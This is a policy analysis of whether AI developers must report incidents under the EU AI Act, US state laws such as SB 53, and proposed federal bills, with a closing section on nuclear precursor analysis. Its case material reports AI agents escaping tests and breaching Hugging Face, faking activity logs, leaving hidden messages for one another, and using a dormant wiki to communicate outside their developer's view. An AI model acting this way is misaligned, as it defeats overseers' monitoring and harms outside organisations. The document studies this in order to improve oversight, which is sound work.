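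Outside experts mostly doubt that the duty begins before market launch. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays reporting by Euronews, specialists consider the Act inapplicable to incidents in pre-launch tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", which are hard to apply when a model has interacted with real systems without formally entering the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, disagrees with the sceptics. He told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that has left its controlled environment.

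On the wording alone, the sceptics have the better case if the model was never on the market. But the Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model can have dangerous capabilities before its launch. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and a company would first have to challenge a decision.

### The Code of Practice, and which texts bind

Article 55 does not define "undue delay" in days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission has endorsed as a way for companies to demonstrate compliance, fills the gap. A signatory's deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved, and depends on the kind of incident:

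- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

After the first report, the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then send a final report within 60 days.

Three of the four categories closely follow the Act's definition, but the fourth, cybersecurity, does not appear in it. This category includes cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to somewhere outside the developer's control. Neither necessarily causes a death, a power grid failure or serious property damage. Signatories to the Code are therefore expected to report some events that the Act, read literally, may not cover.

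The Code is voluntary. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment, and Meta has not signed. A company outside the Code must still report incidents under Article 55, but that article sets no deadline in days and has no explicit cybersecurity category.

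| Text | Legal status | Bearing on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the AI Act | Binding | Exclude research and testing before market placement, except real-world testing |
| Recitals of the AI Act | Help courts to interpret the articles | Mention incidents that a model's development causes |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Not binding on companies or courts; indicate how the AI Office will enforce the Act | Count the lifecycle from the start of pre-training |
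| Code of Practice | Voluntary; a means of demonstrating compliance | Commits signatories to manage systemic risk along the whole lifecycle |
| Guidance on Article 73 | Published as a draft | Concerns high-risk systems on the market |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The breach involved two models, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) could apply to one but not the other. The exclusion covers testing before a model is placed on the market, so it would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model, if OpenAI had already made it available in the EU. OpenAI might argue that the tested version was a different, unreleased model because it had reduced the safeguards for the test. That argument would be risky for a developer, since it implies that a company can take a released model out of the Act's scope by switching off its refusals.

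OpenAI could also point out that Sol was not the main cause, since the company attributed the activity primarily to the unreleased research model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. But "primarily" leaves some role for Sol, and the Act's definition includes incidents that a system leads to indirectly. If Sol's agents contributed to the intrusion in any significant way, OpenAI probably cannot avoid the duty by blaming the other model. If they did not, the duty depends on whether Article 55 covers the research model. OpenAI never placed that model on the market in the ordinary sense, so the Commission would need to apply one of its wider readings.

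The harm is also hard to establish. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the breach disrupted critical infrastructure. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, which may have infringed fundamental-rights obligations if the rows contained personal data that EU law protects. It is not clear from the published accounts whether they did. The clean-up presumably cost Hugging Face money, but whether that is serious harm to property is a matter of judgement. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the breach.

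A cybersecurity breach on this scale fits the Code's five-day category. The Commission has also stated in non-binding guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. As a signatory, OpenAI had agreed to report such breaches, and it would have been awkward for the company to argue that a takeover of another firm's servers was not serious. But the Code is voluntary and cannot add a fifth kind of harm to the four in the Act. If OpenAI had refused to report and the Commission had fined it, the Commission would have had to show that the breach met the definition in Article 3(49).

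Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the breach had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article to support their doubt about the definition, and say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. Readers who know the article only through that citation could misunderstand its conclusion.

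A later incident could fall outside the duty. If OpenAI had run the same test with the research model alone, the simplest ground for applying the Act, that a released model took part, would not apply. The Anthropic incident involving an internal research model was close to this. No released model contributed to that intrusion, and the research model stopped it, so there may have been little harm to report. A developer who wanted to avoid reporting such an incident could make a respectable legal case. The case would be even stronger for a training run, since training clearly falls within "research, testing and development".

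### What the companies reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well within the Code's five-day limit. It is less clear whether Anthropic met the limit. It had found its three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July, so it could have told the Commission before publication and still missed the deadline by a day.

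OpenAI's record of reporting less serious incidents is less consistent. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If OpenAI's account is accurate, that interpretation would be correct.

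Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, in which its agents occupied the dormant site for two months and left roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Regnier confirmed that OpenAI submitted a report. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Next Web's account relies on a named official, which is some reason to prefer it. Regnier would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI acted without undue delay.

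The wiki case also shows a weakness in the harm threshold. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable damage, so it is doubtful that OpenAI was legally required to report the activity. Yet a regulator would presumably want to know that agents had found a way to communicate outside their developer's view. Outside researchers discovered the activity before any regulator did.

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She also said that providers always have to report an incident, but the Act requires reports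 only of serious incidents.

### The AI Office's enquiries

The AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to run its own tests, and require a provider to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, on subjects including security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release.

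Its enquiries then narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without independent verification, the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent requests for information. Fischer and Presta say the Office found OpenAI's disclosure of the breach insufficient, but Constantin refers only to the voluntary documents from both companies and does not report a finding that OpenAI's incident report broke the law.

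On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. The location matters if the Commission means to rely on Regnier's argument, which requires an effect on the internal market. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

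In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of that report, the "investigation" in the October headlines had not become a formal proceeding, and the Commission had found no breach of the Act.

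Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This charge would have two advantages over one of failing to report: Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission would not have to prove that the breach caused a listed harm. The Commission would still have to deal with the exclusion in Article 2(8). If it succeeded, the decision would establish that the Act applies to unreleased models in at least some circumstances, and the same reasoning would probably apply to the reporting duty.

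Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web points out that supplying incomplete information can also lead to a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that fines were the Office's strongest power and that it could not restrict models from the European market. He seems to understate its powers, since Wilson Sonsini lists a power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. However, a research model that was never on sale could not be withdrawn from the market.

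### Proposals to change the exclusion

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exclusion. He told MLex that a promise to assess incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators would need to update the Act if the exclusion covers models that break out of their tests. He sees the risk as arising once the developer has the technology, before any public launch.

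Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, have complained that current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase and leave Europeans "unprotected", The New Indian Express reports. Their main demand concerns the EU's shelved rules on liability for harm from AI, which would help victims claim compensation but would not oblige a developer to tell anyone about an escape.

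The Commission rejects the criticism and says the Act is "fully fit for purpose". It has a reason to avoid an amendment while its enquiries continue, because proposing to bring testing within the Act would suggest that testing is currently outside it. To make a developer report an escape like the one to the German wiki, legislators would have to change three provisions or write a separate duty for control incidents. If they only deleted the exclusion, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model would still leave out research models, and Article 3(49) would still require a listed harm.

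Benifei also doubts that the AI Office can enforce the existing rules with its staff of around 125, which he considers far too few for the risks involved. A wider duty would bring the Office more reports, many about events with no visible harm, so their value as warnings would depend partly on whether it had the staff to read them.

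## Which events must be reported under US law

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents, but California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define the term identically. Unlike in the EU's AI Act, the duty does not depend on release. The state laws still don't cover most of the events of 2026, mainly because those events did too little harm.

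### The definition of a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
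- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every clause except the one on deception applies only after harm has happened. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. If an agent escaped and wiped a company's files without physically hurting anyone, that would not count as a reportable loss of control either.

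The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
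- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths as too small, and it excludes any cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out, however large. The definition might also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times, since the deaths would not come from a single incident.

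SB 53 requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event is already a critical safety incident. The Institute observes that in most cases the rule will therefore apply only after some harm has occurred and more is imminent. Deception is the exception, because it need only increase risk to count as a critical safety incident.

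### How far the duty depends on phase

SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". This duty doesn't depend on whether the developer has deployed the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Deployment triggers other duties, such as publishing a transparency report. A developer becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a sufficiently large model, and the incident-reporting form must cover whether the incident was associated with internal use. The legislature evidently expected some reports about models that no customer had used.

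Events are therefore excluded mostly because they fall below the harm threshold. When Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's production database during a test, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The developer would have had no more reason to file a report if a customer's copy of a released model had done the same thing.

Phase still matters in a few places. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model may not qualify early in its training run. The count includes later reinforcement learning, and a model that has begun to use tools will usually be well into its training, so this gap is probably small. The deception clause exempts certain evaluations. The bill text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in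 whole or in part in New York State". A popular released model will almost certainly operate in New York. A research model that a company trains and tests entirely in other states may not, so the territorial condition could exclude those phases without mentioning them.

Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must file the periodic reports, which summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" is a weakness because a company that makes fewer assessments has less to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that without a minimum legal standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53 reduces the problem somewhat by requiring large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, which must cover internal-use risk.

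SB 53 does not define internal use. Staff who write code with an unreleased model are clearly using it internally, but it is less clear whether testing a model's hacking ability counts as internal use. A developer could decide that it does not and leave its evaluations out of the summaries. That reading fits poorly with the law's purpose, because the framework must address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use, and evaluations are among the more likely settings for this to happen.

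### The three laws compared

The New York column below follows the legislature's text, with the effective date taken from Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois column mostly follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates the signed act. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms the signed law's recipients, 72-hour deadline and internal-use summaries. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the law's effective date.

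| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
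| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
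| Internal-use summaries from large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
| Public access to reports | None; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | None; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | None; anonymised annual summary from 2029 |
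| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The last row covers a different set of developers than the first. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a very capable model, fail to report an incident, and face no fine under these provisions.

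The reporting duties may cover few companies. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test for a large developer. The count depends on public information about computing power, which developers do not have to disclose in their transparency reports. Anthropic was not on the January list, and outsiders could not easily check whether it belonged there. Checking should become easier in 2027, because the Illinois bill requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and the state to publish a list of those that file.

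New York and Illinois also set a clearer starting point for the deadline. A Californian developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation concluded that the event qualified. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois leaves less room for that argument. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, a developer that made the connection on 20 July would have had until 4 August in California, and until about 23 July under the other two laws if they had been in force. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made the news public sooner.

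The reports need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether internal use was involved. States exempt them from public-records requests, although agencies may share incident reports with other parts of government. California's law and the Illinois bill list the documents that officials may share, and neither list includes the internal-use summaries. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits on sharing because the summaries may contain evidence of deceptive behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident, and because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on that evidence.

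### Reports from employees and the public

The state may learn of an incident even if the developer doesn't report it. Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An outside tester or a company whose servers an agent had entered could therefore file a report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

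SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger, so the law relies on individual employees for early warning.

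This protection has gaps that matter for the events of 2026. It does not cover contractors or evaluation companies, although several of Anthropic's break-ins took place in an outside company's environment. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, though an employee can also sue for damages.

### Applying the deception clause to the Hugging Face breach

Only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was killed or injured and no catastrophe followed, so the breach was reportable only if it met every element of the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena examined those elements that month and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. Further evidence that came out in August strengthens the case that it did.

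The clause first requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" that subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this might apply, because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might have just used every available means to solve the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI research centre, published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

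Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever monitors it. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get the test answers and did not deceive anyone "to subvert" monitoring. This defence would be weak if the agents falsified the logs to carry on unnoticed, since an agent can subvert monitoring as a step towards another goal. It would be stronger if the false entries served another purpose in the task. On the whole, the August findings make this element much easier to establish than it was in July.

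The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and nothing suggests it meant to test whether the agents would deceive it or attack a real company.

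Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the exception's wording better. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED's interpretation would make sense if hacking and evading controls were the same behaviour. The two overlap, because the agents used their hacking skills to get out, but if overlap were enough, a developer could treat almost any misconduct during a cyber test as part of the test. The exception presumably exists so that a laboratory doesn't have to file a report each time it deliberately provokes deception.

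The hardest element to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that autonomous hacking raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but argue that most improvements in capability do the same. Because the breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, they consider it far from an event that could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property.

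There is also a reasonable argument that the breach increased catastrophic risk. It involved both an autonomous cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The clause requires an increase in risk, not a catastrophe, so the breach could meet it even though the actual loss was modest. About 700 agents joined an attack on a company that supplies software to other AI developers, and a similar attack with a more destructive aim could do far more damage. But the law doesn't set a baseline for measuring the increase, so it is unclear whether the risk must be higher than the developer's previous estimate, the risk from earlier models, or some acceptable level.

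So the breach probably met the elements on deception and evaluation, but whether it had to be reported depends on a judgement about risk that the statute leaves almost entirely open. Arnold and Llerena point out that, in practice, a state may need an investigation to establish whether an agent deceived its developer or whether the risk rose, yet incident reports are meant to supply that kind of information. The developer is the first to judge whether the event qualifies, and has an obvious interest in concluding that it does not.

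### California's position

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing of the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement specifies which element of a reportable incident was missing. Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its finding on the faked logs, so he could not have considered it unless OpenAI had told the state privately.

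The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was not reassured and told the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell a developer with nothing to report from one that has interpreted the definition narrowly. The annual summary due from 2027 may help a little, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed.

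Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or the takeover of the German wiki. This seems right for Anthropic's July cases, because there is no sign that the models were deceiving Anthropic. The wiki is a closer case because the agents' exchange of messages there could be a way of subverting monitoring, but it would be hard to show that the exchange materially increased catastrophic risk.

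The emergency office's opinion is not final. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and a court would then interpret the clause for itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, and he could also look at provisions other than the reporting duty. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own safety framework, which must cover internal use and the response to critical safety incidents. He could sue on that ground without proving that the breach was reportable, but he would have to find a specific commitment that OpenAI had broken.

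Other states have used general law. A group of 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their letter raised possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Such laws may allow a state to punish a company after an incident becomes public, but they generally do not require the company to report the incident to the state.

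Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener thereby indirectly admitted that SB 53 does not clearly cover it, although in July he had told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for a stronger SB 53.

### The federal government's demand

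At the federal level, developers have faced requests and political pressure more than legal duties. State law may require a company that suffers a break-in to disclose a data breach, but KQED notes that no comparable rules require developers to disclose that their models have escaped. After the July breach, any duty under data-breach law would therefore have fallen on the victim, Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

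The White House took a firmer line in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. Its Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the Force and is also director of national intelligence, demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public. The administration also warned that it would not tolerate late reports, and said it expected companies to compensate victims and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

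This demand covers more than any of the state laws. It has no harm threshold and no phase limit, and it was a response to agents in testing that had done almost no measurable damage. But an official's demand is enforceable only under a statute, a regulation based on one, or a contract. As far as the published accounts show, a company that ignored the Force would not be breaking a reporting law. It would be taking a political risk, because it might lose government business or attract an investigation. For a firm that sells to federal agencies, that could be worse than a $1 million fine.

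The administration may also be offering companies an incentive to report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, reports that the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This is weak evidence of a policy change. If the report is accurate, the recommendation would address the fear of punishment that keeps people from reporting in other industries, but it would not protect a developer from a state attorney general or a private lawsuit.

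State law could make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's, and Illinois has a similar provision. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's, and it then violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Developers would have little reason, though, to choose a federal standard that defines an incident much more broadly.

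### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its main purpose is to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. It would also require companies to report incidents or failures to the government. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) notes that no such duty currently exists. The bill had not become law by early September, when Mission Local wrote that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

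Rozen (2026) explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists more specific triggers, including sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitoring system, changing safety restrictions without authorisation and gaining access to the model's own weights. The government could also act if unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

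These are conditions for an emergency order, and the reporting duty may have a different scope. If it used the same list, it would be much wider than the state laws. If an agent hid its actions from monitoring, the developer would have to report it without first deciding whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The threshold for deaths would be roughly a fifth of California's, and the threshold for damage roughly a tenth. The agents' faked logs in the Hugging Face case would probably have been enough to require a report.

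The penalties are larger too, at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told the magazine that such rules can create a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the minimum and stop competing to do better. He objects mainly to the shutdown powers. His argument is weaker against a reporting duty, because a company that files a report can still exceed the legal minimum in everything else.

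The bill's more serious limitation is that it may not cover models before they are released. According to Anadolu Agency, it would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if a company operated the system, made it available to outside users and earned at least $500 million a year from it. GPT-5.6 Sol might well meet those conditions, but the research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach had no outside users and presumably no revenue. Although Congress received the bill in response to that breach, the bill would not cover the main model involved unless the final wording covers all the models of a company that sells any large one.

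## Precursors, near misses and control incidents

The EU and state laws mostly require a report only after serious harm. A law meant to give early warning would have to cover milder events, and regulators would need a way to pick out the ones worth knowing about. US nuclear regulators have done this since 1979 using the concept of a precursor. In October 2026 three US agencies proposed a different test for AI, the control incident.

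### What makes an event a precursor

The first US study of nuclear precursors, published in 1982, defined them as "important elements in a chain of events" that could end in damage to a reactor's core (quoted in Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The definition covers unusual disturbances and equipment failures that would lead to severe damage if something else also went wrong.

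An event is a precursor of a particular serious accident if it actually happened and one or more further failures would have turned it into that accident. For example, a power cut at a nuclear plant is a precursor of core damage but not of the theft of nuclear material.

Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with it. The table gives a borderline AI case for each; the last two are invented.

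| Term | Meaning | Borderline AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | An event, or a period with a safeguard out of action, that forms part of the path to a particular serious accident | In May 2026 OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. If the same tendency to use any credentials they found also led to the July breach, the May event was a precursor, even though OpenAI has no evidence of a direct connection. |
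| Near miss | An event that could have caused the harm in question but did not | In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and the maintainer refused it. The project's users had a near miss, but the agent had already deceived the maintainer. |
| Hazard (in the narrow sense) | A standing condition that could lead to harm | Anthropic's outside test environment had internet access that Anthropic did not know about. Before any agent used it, the open connection was a hazard. Nuclear analysts might already count it as a precursor, because a safeguard was out of action. |
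| Vulnerability | A specific weakness that someone or something could exploit | An agent notes in its reasoning that it could get past a firewall, but doesn't try. The flaw is a vulnerability, and the agent's discovery of it is arguably a precursor. |
| Poor test result | A measurement of what a model can do or tends to do, with nothing outside the test at stake | A model attacks a forbidden machine on a simulated network. No real machine was in danger, but if the model took the network for a real one, it might well do the same after an escape. |

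The difference between a near miss and a precursor matters most for reporting. A near miss is defined by its outcome, in that it could have caused harm but did not. A precursor is defined by its causes, and may itself do harm. The Hugging Face breach, for example, did some damage but could still be a precursor of a more destructive attack. A near miss may offer few lessons. If an agent almost deletes a hospital's records because a contractor mislabelled one folder, other developers will learn little from it.

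### How nuclear regulators measure precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts start from a computer model of the plant, with branching diagrams of what could follow a fault, depending on whether each safeguard works. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. They then use the model to calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged.

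If the event disturbed the running of the plant, for example by shutting down the reactor or cutting off outside power, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability (CCDP). This is the probability of core damage given that the event occurred:

CCDP = P(core damage | event)

To find it, the model multiplies the probabilities of the further failures in each possible accident sequence, and then adds up the sequences.

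Sometimes equipment is out of action for a while but nothing disturbs the plant. Analysts then calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time the fault lasted:

ΔCDP = P(core damage in that period | fault) − P(core damage in that period | no fault)

If an event involves both a shutdown and faulty equipment, they work out both figures and use the higher one. The NRC sorts the results with three thresholds:

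- at 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶), the event is a precursor;
- at 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), it is an important precursor;
- at 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), it is a significant precursor, and the NRC includes it in reports to Congress.

The bar for disturbances is sometimes higher than 10⁻⁶, so that a routine shutdown in which all the safety equipment works does not count.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. The other generator has a 3% chance of failing. If it does fail, there is a 10% chance that engineers cannot restore power before the core overheats. (These figures are invented, and a real model would have many more sequences.) The calculation is:

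CCDP = 1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

The 1 stands for the generator that failed. The result is 3 in 1,000, so the storm was a significant precursor even though the second generator started and the plant was undamaged. Analysts don't treat a safeguard as certain to work just because it worked this time. If both generators had started, the result would have been 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 9 in 100,000, and the storm would still have been a precursor.

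Now suppose there was no storm, and staff discovered in a routine test that the generator had been broken for 30 days. If the plant loses grid power about 3% of the time in any year, the chance of losing it in those 30 days was about 0.0025. The increase in risk is therefore:

ΔCDP = 0.0025 × (0.003 − 0.00009) ≈ 0.000007

That is 7 in a million, which is enough to count as a precursor but well short of an important one. But if the other generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the plant had no working generator on those five days, and only the engineers' efforts to restore power would have protected the core. Those five days would raise the total to about 47 in a million. The NRC calls such overlapping faults "windowed events", and analysts search a plant's other reports for them. Someone who read only the report on the broken generator would underestimate the danger by a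 factor of more than six.

A contractor screens the reports first and drops about 85% of them. Analysts study the rest, and if they rate an event as a precursor, the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment. The NRC documented 138 precursors in one recent decade, and the last significant one dates from 2002.

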